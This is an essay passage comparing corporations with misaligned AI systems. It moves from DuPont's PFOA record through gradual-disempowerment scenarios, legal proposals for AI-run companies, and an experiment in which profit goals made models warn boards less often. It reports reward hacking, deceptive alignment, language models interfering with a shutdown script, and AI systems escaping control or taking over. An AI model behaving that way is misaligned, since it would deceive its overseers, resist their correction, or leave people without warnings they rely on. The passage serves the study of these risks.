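A better test would compare companies that faced similar choices and chose differently. DuPont's own history provides a rough one. In 1988 it promised to stop making the chlorofluorocarbons that were damaging the ozone layer. It had the same legal form and many of the same shareholders as in 1984, when it turned down the incinerator, and its leader, Richard Heckert, had been on the board then. But independent scientists had published the evidence about chlorofluorocarbons, whereas in 1984 almost nobody outside DuPont and 3M had heard of PFOA. A treaty signed in 1987 also limited every major producer of chlorofluorocarbons, and DuPont hoped to sell the replacements.

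## How far a company resembles a misaligned AI system

DuPont kept using PFOA under successive chief executives as the harm grew. Several writers have compared this sort of behaviour to what AI researchers fear from an advanced AI system, which might harm people while pursuing the goal its developers gave it.

### From Wiener to Stross

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early version of the comparison in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950. He recalled fairy tales about people who regret what they wished for, and thought the lesson applied both to machines of metal and to "machines of flesh and blood", by which he meant bureaus, large laboratories, armies and corporations. In his view, people who put the wrong question to any of them will get the wrong answer. His version covers any large organisation and does not depend on profit or limited liability.

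Kuipers, who classed companies as intelligent agents in 2012, thought there was very little risk of robots taking over the world. He worried more that companies would use their wealth to influence voters and laws. In his most pessimistic scenario, people would be subjugated but would not go extinct, like chickens and dairy cows. He did not think this was inevitable.

In a December 2017 essay for BuzzFeed, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang used the comparison to criticize people who fear AI. Elon Musk had imagined an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. In extracts reprinted in *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022), Chiang suggests that technologists find this plausible because their own companies pursue growth in the same way. He calls corporations machines with "a complete lack of insight". He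 grants that the people who run them are presumably capable of insight, but says capitalism does not reward them for using it.

Later that month another science fiction writer, Charles Stross, told a hackers' conference in Leipzig that corporations are "very old, very slow" AIs. His talk, *Dude, you broke the Future!*, compares them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. He argues that all companies, whatever they sell, share the unstated goal of bringing in revenue, because a company without revenue goes bankrupt or gets bought. Boing Boing (2017) reported the talk under the heading "LLCs are slow AIs".

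### Same mechanism or same result

Two things can behave alike for different reasons. Stross himself remarks that a Boeing 737 and a seagull both fly. If a company and an AI system do harm through the same mechanism, a remedy for one may work for the other, but it may not if only the results are alike.

| Property | Claim about AI | Example from companies | Where the match lies |
|---|---|---|---|
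| Proxy goal | Training rewards something measurable, and the system pursues that instead of what its developers wanted | Wells Fargo's branches pursued the number of accounts | Mechanism |
| Gathering resources | Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal | Companies build up wealth | Mostly the result |
| Resisting correction or closure | A system cannot achieve its goal after people switch it off or change the goal | Companies lobby against rules, and boards fight takeovers | Mostly the result |
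| Hiding information | A system may behave well until its overseers can no longer stop it | DuPont had staff return memos for shredding | Mechanism, if people hide it deliberately |
| Outlasting its parts | Anyone with the files can run the same system on new machines | DuPont kept its policy on PFOA under several chief executives | The result |

Companies most closely resemble misaligned AI systems in how they pursue proxy goals. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for scoring points. The system learned to circle around the targets that earned points and never finished the race. Wells Fargo's staff likewise met their sales targets by opening accounts that no customer had asked for. Both the system and the staff were rewarded for raising a measure, and both found ways to raise it that were useless for its original purpose. One difference is that the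 bank's employees knew they were cheating, whereas the boat-racing system had never learned what a race was for.

AI researchers call this problem outer misalignment. They distinguish it from inner misalignment, in which a system ends up pursuing a goal other than the one its developers set. The corporate counterpart of inner misalignment is the depot manager who spends the safety budget on his office. The depot's owners can check for this by reading the accounts and visiting the office, but *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes that designers cannot yet reliably detect when and why even simple AI systems will pursue certain subgoals.

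The usual argument that AI systems would seek resources is that resources help with almost any goal. A strawberry-picking AI, for example, could pick more with more land, money and computing power. A manager who saves cash for a later expansion reasons in the same way. But for a company, wealth is close to being the goal itself, and Kuipers mainly explains its accumulation by selection. He points out that people design robots, so a robot may or may not have a drive to survive. Companies also hand over resources when their owners want them. The Sacklers took billions out of Purdue, and an AI system hoarding money for its own purposes would presumably have tried to stop them.

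Owners can be just as relaxed about closure. A shareholder who sells a £90 share for £96 need not care whether the company still exists next year. Stross says the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500 share index fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20, largely because companies buy one another. Directors who resist a takeover may only be trying to keep their jobs. The worry with AI systems is that pursuing their goal would itself lead them to resist being shut down. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research reported that some language models had interfered with a script due to shut down their computer while they worked through maths problems, though it is unclear why they did so.

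Companies resemble misaligned AI systems more closely in how they hide information. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system behaves well only until it is powerful enough to pursue other goals. Volkswagen did something similar when it fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. The company and the AI system both benefit from concealment because the penalty depends on discovery. But much of what GM's leaders did not know about the ignition switch had failed to reach them even though no one hid it, and a search for liars would not have found it.

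A company and an AI system outlast their parts in very different ways. A company's goals survive through its contracts, procedures and hiring, and new people can change those goals. An AI system's behaviour depends largely on stored numbers. Anyone with access can copy these numbers exactly, but no one can duplicate a company by copying a file.

### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when pursuing an incomplete goal does more harm than good. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and wants more of each. She cannot change the world herself, so she gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, and each feature has a lowest possible level. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise its score on the goal as high as possible.

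Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature missing from the goal ends up at its lowest level. If one of these features were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature included in the goal. That would increase its score, so the robot could not have settled yet.

The paper illustrates the model with a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and they value the site at the sum of the four. None of the four numbers can fall below 0, and because users' time and attention are limited, their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers tell the system to maximise only those two. Suppose the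 site starts with high diversity and well-being.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score on the goal | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, but the total value rises at first and then falls below its starting level. Designers who checked partway through would have concluded that the system was working well.

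In this example the damage stops when diversity and well-being reach 0. The second theorem gives conditions under which the total can fall below any level. The missing features must be able to get bad enough, and for every number u, the set of possible states that the person values at u or more must be bounded. Loosely, this means that if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or unacceptable. These sets are bounded, for instance, if the benefit of each extra unit of a feature shrinks towards nothing relative to the resources it uses, and a few technical conditions also hold.

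For a company, the goal would be profit, and one feature missing from that goal would be the safety of people who live near the depot. The theorem then predicts that the managers will reduce that safety as far as they can. It also allows for a long period in which profit and general welfare rise together, so the good that companies have done is not evidence against the theorem.

Some of the model's assumptions fit companies badly, though. The robot never stops until its score is as high as possible, whereas Alchian's firms survive by making any profit at all. In the model, lowering any feature missing from the goal also frees resources for the goal. In a real company this is true of only some protections, which may be why plants cut back only on the expensive ones after the *Bestfoods* ruling. The robot's goal never changes, while legislators can change what is profitable by taxing or fining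 a company.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the robot can do better if the last assumption is relaxed, so that the person can revise the goal at regular intervals, each time naming the features she currently values most relative to the resources they use. The robot will then make the world better at each stage, provided that it does not waste resources, change the world faster than she can react, or stop her revising the goal. If it can waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of something she values for a tiny gain in its score, and in the worst case her best option is to switch it off at once.

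DuPont met neither of the other two conditions. Its pollution spread for decades before the courts reacted, and it had helped shape the law meant to control such chemicals.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to forbid the robot from changing anything the goal does not mention. Any rise in its score is then a real gain. Legal limits, such as those on emissions, do this for companies one feature at a time. But someone has to think of each feature first, and they accept that protecting a large set of unlisted things is hard.

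### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists have long studied instructions that leave things out. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that designing a reward for an AI system is like writing a contract for a human agent. A complete contract would state what the agent earns for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time, and a court cannot check some of what matters. They give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which does not mention what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

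Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel in AI for each of these reasons. Designers also fail to foresee side effects and run short of time, and they do not yet know how to make a system learn some rewards. The two conclude that errors in rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If they are right, developers cannot count on finding a perfect reward and should plan for what happens when the reward is wrong.

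Human contracts mostly work despite their gaps. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and there is a vase in her way. Her contract does not mention the vase, but she walks around it because she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. She also knows a court would read a duty of reasonable care into her contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has none of these reasons to avoid the vase and will knock it over.

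A general rule against disturbing things would not solve this. If the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured people, nobody will care about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think AI systems will need a way to consult the norms of the people around them, as the worker does. Their robot learns only from its reward. A language model trained on human writing can usually infer that people want the vase left intact, but it may not act on this if its training rewarded something else.

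This reading suggests that a company starts out better aligned than a robot with the same written goal, because its staff bring these unwritten terms to work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a Google algorithm that labelled photographs of black people as gorillas. They describe Google as an artificial agent too, but one that takes such an insult into account because its employees and shareholders have ethics and because it can lose customers and advertisers. Neighbours who do not know what is in their water cannot put any of this pressure on a company. A company can also weaken its staff's sense of the unwritten terms, for example by giving them a form that covers only the financial return on a safety measure.

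One remedy from economics is to "sell the firm to the agent", so that the manager keeps all the profit and has a strong incentive to earn it. For AI, this would mean rewarding a system for its wider effects on a business as well as for its own task. A photo-labelling system might then lose reward if it caused bad publicity or drove users away. That could make the system serve the company better, but it would do little for outsiders if the company's goal doesn't include their interests.

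In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses agency law and economics to identify familiar problems with AI agents, which may know things their users do not, exercise discretion and fail to be loyal. The usual remedies are to reward agents well, watch them and punish them when they break the rules. Kolt doubts that these will work on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. A bonus or the threat of dismissal influences a manager because he wants money for his life outside the company.

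### What holds companies back

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an essay usually attributed to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the fullest list of differences. It mainly argues against the claim that companies are already superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human.

Companies outperform individuals on work they can divide among many people. No single engineer could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. But a company the size of Microsoft that had to win at the board game Go in 2010 could have done little better than hire the world's strongest player. Garry Kasparov, the chess champion, beat a team that anyone in the world could join. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, adds that ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

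Suppose everyone in a company proposes one plan, and the quality of the plans follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten plans will score about 115 on average, the best of a hundred about 125 and the best of a thousand about 132. Each tenfold increase in staff raises the best plan's score by less than the one before. The managers also have to recognise the best plan, so the company is unlikely to adopt an idea that is too clever for all of them.

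Companies are also slow. A thousand people can write more software in a year than one person can, but they cannot write an operating system in a minute. Their slowness gives courts and regulators time to respond. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener worried that machines would remove this advantage, because people might not understand what a fast machine was doing until long after it had finished, when their criticism would be too late to matter.

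The people in a company also don't all work towards the same goal. Arbital observes that companies often seem to have worse strategies than their own chief executives would choose, and that they put little effort into improving how they make decisions. Few have set up internal markets in which staff bet on whether a project will finish on time, perhaps because the results would embarrass managers. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, could improve its own reasoning and run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

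The people in a company can also refuse an order, leak documents or resign. Arbital points out that even a tobacco company employs people who would object to being turned into paperclips. Executives can face prison for crimes that benefit the company, and they would not receive all of the benefit. Kuipers doubts that a company can feel guilt, but suggests that it might learn to rely on its members' consciences as it already relies on their imaginations.

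Employees' ability to refuse to take part protects against some harms much better than others. Nearly everyone at a company would refuse to help destroy the world, because they and their families live in it. Far fewer will resign when the risk is to strangers and they know little about it, and the company may be able to replace those who do. It can also dismiss people who speak up, as Wells Fargo did.

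Finally, companies operate among institutions at least as powerful as themselves. Governments can tax a company, fine it or break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil in 1911. Other companies compete with it, and its suppliers can stop dealing with it. Arbital argues that an AI system with a large enough lead in intelligence might have no equals, and could ignore any it did have.

### When software replaces the staff

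Some of these brakes depend on a company needing people. Stross said in 2017 that companies were quickly automating their work and would keep each employee only until software could do the job more efficiently. Kuipers had already imagined a company, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or shareholders. He thought companies might reasonably work towards this if they saw labour only as a cost.

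Suppose eight engineers know about a danger, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it to a regulator. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 57 percent. If the company replaces them with eight copies of one AI system, the copies will probably all make the same choice when given the same facts, so the chance may stay close to 10 percent. The company also no longer runs the risk that a disgruntled engineer will leave and disclose internal documents.

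The same uniformity could make companies safer. If a developer trained the system to report such dangers reliably, all eight copies would do so, and none would have an income to lose by reporting. The system's records might also be easier to search than an engineer's memory. So the outcome depends on what the developer trains the system to do and whether the company that uses it can change that. Speed is harder to offset, because a company that makes decisions in seconds could do a great deal of damage before its regulator next meets, and an economy with many such companies could do more.

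### Two opposite conclusions

Some people infer from the comparison that AI is manageable. Companies are powerful and have goals that differ from the public's, yet they have made many countries rich, and the law has restrained most of them. *How to Count AIs* applies this reasoning by proposing a type of company for AI agents, the "A-corp", which would let them own property in their own right. It argues that agents with bad goals would try to acquire resources anyway, and that an A-corp would lead them to do so where the authorities could watch them, confiscate their assets and shut them down.

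This would be useful against an AI system that is weaker than the courts, but less useful against one that obeyed the law while it grew rich and stopped obeying once nobody could enforce it. *How to Count AIs* discusses this possibility and accepts that A-corps could not solve the whole problem.

Chiang and Stross are more pessimistic, concluding that society handles misaligned agents badly even when they are slow and consist of people. The DuPont case gives them some support, because its managers thought no faster than the regulators did and still stayed ahead of them. Chiang said he worried far more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about a superintelligent AI. He did not want to abolish capitalism. *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017) quotes him hoping that companies will have the kind of wake-up call that leads people to rethink their priorities. Hart and Zingales's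 model suggests why this might be difficult, since a company that changed its priorities could be bought by someone who still held the old ones.

The comparison is a weak reason to dismiss the risk from AI. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to Chiang on the blog Slate Star Codex, likens dismissing the risk this way to arguing that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant because stars already work in a similar way. If companies show that a badly chosen goal can do harm, that is some reason to expect the same from a machine with a badly chosen goal. Arbital similarly objects to calling companies "the real danger" without first showing that superintelligent AI is harmless or unlikely.

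## Economies in which AI systems run companies

Some researchers have described AI disasters in which no system turns on its makers. In these accounts companies do most of the damage, and for a long time they seem to be doing well. These disasters unfold more slowly than the revolt by a single system that people who worry about AI often imagine.

### Three accounts of a slow disaster

In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argues that because machine learning relies on trial and error, it will probably help much more with goals that people can easily measure than with others. A campaign, for example, can try many messages to learn which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it cannot learn this way how to help him decide whether she deserves his vote, because no quick test would show whether it had helped.

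In Christiano's account, companies use AI to increase their profits, a measurable goal. They do this at first by serving customers, but eventually the most profitable methods are manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. For a while people recognise and forbid these abuses, but the economy becomes too complicated for them to follow. They then need AI to design the rules as well, and can judge the rules only by further measurements. Shareholders still own the companies, but when they try to use their profits to change the world, their advisers trick them into thinking they have succeeded. People do get richer for a time, so even experts disagree about whether anything is wrong.

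In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) tells a story about software that helps managers run companies. It works so well that managers let it do nearly all of their work, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade faster with one another than with anyone else. Together they come to cover materials, construction, power and robot factories, so they can operate without any outside company. Critch calls this network the "production web".

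The companies' human workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap that nobody can easily prove harm in court, and the companies' boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them happy. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people cannot shut down the companies and depend on them for basic needs. The factories gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

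Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks automating instead of being bypassed, and the ending is the same each time. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will still get there if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Changing one company or shutting down one AI system might make little difference while the competition between companies continues.

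In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to governments and culture. They argue that an economy serves people largely because it needs them. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60 percent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 percent, so companies have to hire people and make things that people will buy. If AI does the work, companies have less need to do either.

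Companies that insist on close human oversight would probably lose business to companies that let AI decide. The change could start before the AI is ready. If an accountancy firm expects AI to do its work in five years, it has little reason to train new accountants, and it may later have nobody who can take the work back. People might remain comfortable but lose their say over what the economy produces. In a worse scenario, AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

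Each account relies on much the same features of companies. A company can own mines and computers, and it keeps them after its staff have gone. It can reinvest its profits indefinitely, because shareholders cannot demand their capital back. Its goals can also outlast the people who chose them. In Critch's story, the companies still run on software that someone trained early on to copy good business practice. Competition penalises any company that stops to let people check what the software is doing, for the same reasons that it penalises a factory for protecting its neighbours.

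Limited liability matters much less here, because these disasters could happen even if owners had to pay for the harm. A partnership with the same software and rivals would face similar pressure.

### What people can do that software may not

Kulveit and colleagues think people influence companies mostly without trying to, through their work and purchases. The table shows the influence people might lose as AI replaces them.

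| People replaced | How they restrain companies now | What changes without them |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | They strike, resign, refuse orders or avoid harmful industries | A harmful company can get capable AI workers as easily as any other |
| Managers | They notice problems and can explain their decisions to a board or a court | Decisions may be too fast and too numerous for anyone to review |
| Customers | They boycott companies, or simply buy something else | A company that sells mainly to other AI-run companies need not please them |

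The third row depends on the first. Most customers have money because they or someone in their family works, so people who lose their wages also lose much of their power as buyers. Training AI workers to refuse harmful orders would not restore those wages.

### Would an AI loyal to shareholders stop?

When Critch published his stories, Christiano asked why an AI chief executive that wanted what its shareholders wanted would let any of this happen. It could tell the board where the company was heading and pay out the profits when shareholders asked. If food and oxygen were running short, it should work at least as hard to secure them as steel. Christiano concluded that the AI systems in the production web must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, although the stories do not present this as the cause.

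Critch replied that boards would give up their chance to hear the warning. In his scenario, the AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly so that the directors can check it is doing what they want. These meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to make more decisions alone. It may warn them that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, but they fear their rivals and tell it to go ahead. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but none can safely do so alone, and competition law may make it hard for them to agree.

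Christiano thought an AI that kept the directors happy while drifting away from what they wanted was a textbook case of misalignment. The disagreement is partly about the word "misalignment" and partly about how much a company would lose by continuing to consult people.

Christiano thought a company would lose very little by giving some of its income to people. Suppose most companies reinvest 99 percent of their income, but one reinvests 95 percent and gives away the rest. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, then by the time the others have grown 10,000-fold, this company has grown about 6,900-fold and keeps roughly 69 percent of its original share of the economy. Christiano's own rough estimate was half. So a company could apparently be quite generous for a very long time without disappearing.

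Consulting people takes time as well as money. Suppose companies that wait for human approval grow by 10 percent a year and companies that don't wait grow by 30 percent. If each group starts with half the market, the companies that wait have about 16 percent of it after ten years. Nobody has measured how much time or money consulting people takes in AI-run companies. Critch's account is plausible if human review slows a company down a great deal, and much less plausible if the company can limit review to its most important decisions.

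Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that a slow decline could last. In the discussion below Christiano's essay, he argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse problems such as manipulative social media. If they had lost the power to do that, he thought, they would soon lose control of nearly everything. Christiano agreed that his account was misleading in one respect, because the slow stage might last only about a year before AI systems took over openly. He had focused on that stage because it was people's last chance to prevent the disaster. He also said that, in his median expectation, people would solve alignment well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

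### Does the loss of control need misaligned AI?

Christiano meant his essay to describe what happens if people fail to align AI systems with what they want. Kulveit and colleagues make a broader claim, that people could lose control even if each AI system followed its instructions. A purchasing system could find the cheapest supplier, and a hiring system the cheapest worker, both as instructed. Such systems together might still leave most people with no job and no influence.

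Even if every AI system faithfully serves its company's owners, people who own no shares could lose control. If a tenth of the population owned all the shares, everyone else could lose their wages and their ability to strike. The shareholders would then be misaligned principals, like the owners of the leaking depot, unless they chose to share the proceeds.

It is harder to explain how the owners would lose control too. Either their AI systems would have to pursue something the owners did not want, or the owners would have to keep delegating because they could not agree to stop. Critch relies on the second explanation. Shulman replied that competition is dangerous mainly because it leads people to give badly aligned systems too much freedom. He thought that systems that tried to help their users and did not lie to them would remove most of the risk.

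So aligning AI with shareholders would probably protect shareholders quite well. It would give much less protection to people who own nothing, and they are the ones who most need their governments to act.

### Would governments act in time?

Shulman expected governments to step in. In 2021 he pointed out that a few powers controlled much of the world economy, and that they had regulated companies and invaded countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. He argued that if AI advisers honestly told political leaders that they and everyone else would die, the leaders would have strong reason to make a deal. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance that competing cultures would give up control of their technology this century to the point that humanity died out. He gave a takeover by a single system at most about a 3 percent chance.

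In one of Critch's stories, governments demand detailed reports from automated companies and their banks. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to loosen their own rules or lose influence. When people finally ask governments to close the production web, the governments cannot do so without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

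Taxing AI-run companies and giving the money to everyone could make up for lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that it could also leave people with even less power. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive and cooperative, which gives it a reason to educate them and listen to them. A government funded by AI profits may need its citizens no more than some oil-rich governments do, and they would depend on it for their income. This danger is real but not inevitable. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, although it was one before it found oil and it still taxes its workers.

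Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts like this leave out too much of how societies behave. He reads *Gradual Disempowerment* as including feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People form opinions about a technology before they see its effects, organise for or against it, and sometimes change its course. He therefore expects major conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist, and calls such a break a "social singularity".

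Kulveit and colleagues had considered whether people would notice and resist. They argued that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades, which would make resistance harder over time. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that billions of people would lose their livelihoods without resisting, but less reason to think they would win. The conflict could also do great harm.

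There are signs that public authorities will react to AI companies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued the OpenAI Foundation in November 2026, alleging that OpenAI had endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. But it is much easier to sue over particular incidents than over a gradual loss of influence, because the plaintiff can point to what went wrong and when.

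In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks this problem would remain even if people avoided the faster disasters, and that he knows of no good solution. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim to have one either, but they suggest starting with measurement, such as tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and what share of GDP comes from AI, counted separately from labour and other capital.

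### Companies with no human members

The companies in these accounts still have human owners, at least on paper. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law might already allow a company without any. His argument concerns the LLC, whose owners the law calls members:

1. A woman sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the contract that sets the company's internal rules, which says that the company will do whatever a certain computer program decides.
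3. She transfers the program and some money to the company.
4. She resigns, leaving the company with no members.

The program is still not a legal person, but it controls a company that is, and through that company it can own property, make contracts and sue. A model statute on which many states have based their own laws requires an LLC to close after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that an operating agreement could override this requirement, because the statute does not list it among the rules that members cannot change. If that failed, two LLCs could each become the other's only member.

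Other lawyers are not convinced. Matthew Scherer argued that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts would not accept the result. The model statute defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is unclear what would bind a company with no members. State laws also differ. Under Delaware's LLC statute, a company that loses its last member generally has to close unless someone takes that member's place. Delaware also requires corporate directors to be human. No court appears to have decided whether a program can run an LLC with no members.

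Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's argument and was alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he predicted that companies controlled by software would do best in crime and terrorism. A program cannot go to prison, so it has an advantage over human criminals in the businesses that prison is meant to deter. Owning a company would also help conceal the program, since customers and suppliers would see only an ordinary business.

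LoPucki thought governments would find this hard to stop. They often do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to another state or country if the rules change. States also compete for registration fees, so each has a reason to be lenient. Congress tried to address the first problem in 2021 with a law that required most companies to report their human owners. The requirement took effect only in January 2024, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies.

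Criminals can already hide behind shell companies, so some of the danger LoPucki describes exists without AI. His argument also does not depend on Bayern being right about LLCs without members, because a program would have nearly as much freedom in an LLC whose human owner never looked at what it did, or where a person was paid to sign the forms.

### A company for AI agents

Bayern and LoPucki wrote about programs that might come to run companies unnoticed under existing law. Under the A-corp proposal in *How to Count AIs*, AI agents would run companies openly, and each company would have identifiable human owners.

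The proposal is meant to solve two problems. The first is finding the person behind an AI agent. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to speed up her home internet, and it creates seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Months later, the police tell her that her home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one made the decision. The law would recognise an action as an A-corp's only if the action carried the company's digital certificate. Investigators could then trace the action to the company's human owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

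The second problem is how to punish the AI agents themselves, so that they have a reason to obey the law when no person is watching. Fining one copy of a program may achieve nothing if another copy made the decision. The solution in *How to Count AIs* relies on AI agents' need for resources, especially the computing power they run on. If the A-corp holds these resources, a court can take some of them when the company does harm. The AI manager will then have a reason to prevent the harm, even if it has no regard for the law, because a fine would leave it with fewer resources to pursue its own goals.

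The manager would also have to choose carefully which other agents to trust with the certificate, since an agent with different goals could waste the company's money. Companies whose managers chose badly would run out of money and computing power. Over time, the surviving A-corps should each pursue a fairly consistent set of goals, which would make them easier for the law to influence.

This leverage is limited by what the A-corp stands to lose. An A-corp with assets of £100,000 would refuse to spend £20,000 on the depot's precaution, for the same reason that the depot's human owners did, unless the law also required it to hold more assets or buy insurance. A court also cannot take resources that the agents have hidden elsewhere. As in Critch's production web, competition would favour A-corps that guard their resources well, whether or not their goals are good for anyone else.

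*How to Count AIs* expects too few people to adopt A-corps voluntarily, so it considers making them compulsory. Blycha and colleagues would instead register each AI system as a legal object tied to an identified person or company, without putting AI agents in charge of companies. Software containing the system's legal limits would check its actions as it works.

### State laws against AI personhood

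At least three US states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals, the natural environment and inanimate objects. North Dakota excludes AI from its legal definition of a person, and Utah forbids public bodies from granting or recognising personhood for AI.

On their face, these laws do little about the companies that worried LoPucki. In Bayern's scheme the legal person is the LLC, and the program only determines what it does. An A-corp would work similarly, although someone might argue in court that creating one gives AI personhood under another name. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would deny AI systems personhood and also bar them from owning property or serving as directors or managers of a company.

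## Experiments with AI agents given a company's goals

Companies can give AI systems work even where the law bars those systems from directing a company. They already use language models to review documents, write advertisements and produce software. They usually steer a model with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions for every task and may include the company's goals. Researchers have begun to use fictional companies to test how such goals change what models do.

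### Warnings that stop short of the board

In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) had eight language models, each from a different developer, review documents for an invented maker of cleaning products. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that four was still below the number that had to be reported to the board. In another, near misses clustered on one shift, which a manager attributed to better reporting. In the third, an eye-irritation score was on the borderline between two hazard classes. Each time, a company expert offered a reassuring explanation that a sensible reviewer could have accepted or questioned.

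In a third of the trials, the prompt stated no overall goal. In another third, it said that the model's main objective was to maximise profit, and that it should neither escalate routine matters nor miss serious risks. In the rest, it also listed the costs of both kinds of mistake. There were 3,600 trials, 50 for each combination of conditions. Three other language models then judged whether each answer raised the concern or accepted the reassurance.

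The plain profit goal raised the share of answers that accepted the reassurance by 6.8 percentage points. Models recommended telling the board in 74.4 percent of trials without the goal and 60.5 percent with it. When the prompt also listed the costs of both mistakes, they recommended it in 66.0 percent. The models also rated the same dangers as less severe.

Over 99 percent of the models' written reasoning acknowledged the risk, but the profit goal changed how they used financial arguments. Without the goal, 56 percent of the reasoning gave a financial case for escalating, for example that an investigation would cost less than a later claim. With the goal, this fell to 46 percent, and financial arguments for dismissing the risk rose from 24 to 36 percent. Written reasoning may not show what produced an answer, but the finding that the models warned the board less often does not depend on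 that reasoning.

This resembles the way managers soften bad news as they pass it up. If two such reviewers, deciding independently, both had to pass a warning on before it reached the board, it would get through about 55 percent of the time without the profit goal and 37 percent with it. Two copies of one model would probably agree more often than independent reviewers, so the second would block fewer of the warnings that the first let through.

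The effect varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini became more than 15 points more likely to accept the reassurance, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model barely changed. The average could have been much larger or smaller with a different set of eight models.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the profit goal. In a follow-up with four models, So removed the advice about escalation and varied only the goal, with 360 trials for each wording. In the table, p is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the wording had no effect.

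| Goal in the prompt | Rise in answers accepting the reassurance (points) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 9.7 | 0.003 |
| Growth | 9.7 | 0.003 |
| Profit | 8.3 | 0.011 |
| Sound business judgment | 7.2 | 0.027 |
| Aligned with stakeholders | 6.4 | 0.051 |
| Profit plus safety | 6.4 | 0.051 |
| Reasonable diligence | 6.1 | 0.062 |
| Safety only | 0.6 | 0.93 |

He concludes that what the goal aims at matters, because profit-serving goals made models more relaxed and a safety goal did not. But the stakeholder wording, which is not obviously about profit, had nearly as large an effect as the profit wording. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the table can't be used to rank the business goals, and even the gap between "profit plus safety" and "safety only" could be due to chance. A more cautious reading is that almost any businesslike goal may make some models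 less inclined to raise an alarm, and that mentioning safety alongside profit may not prevent this.

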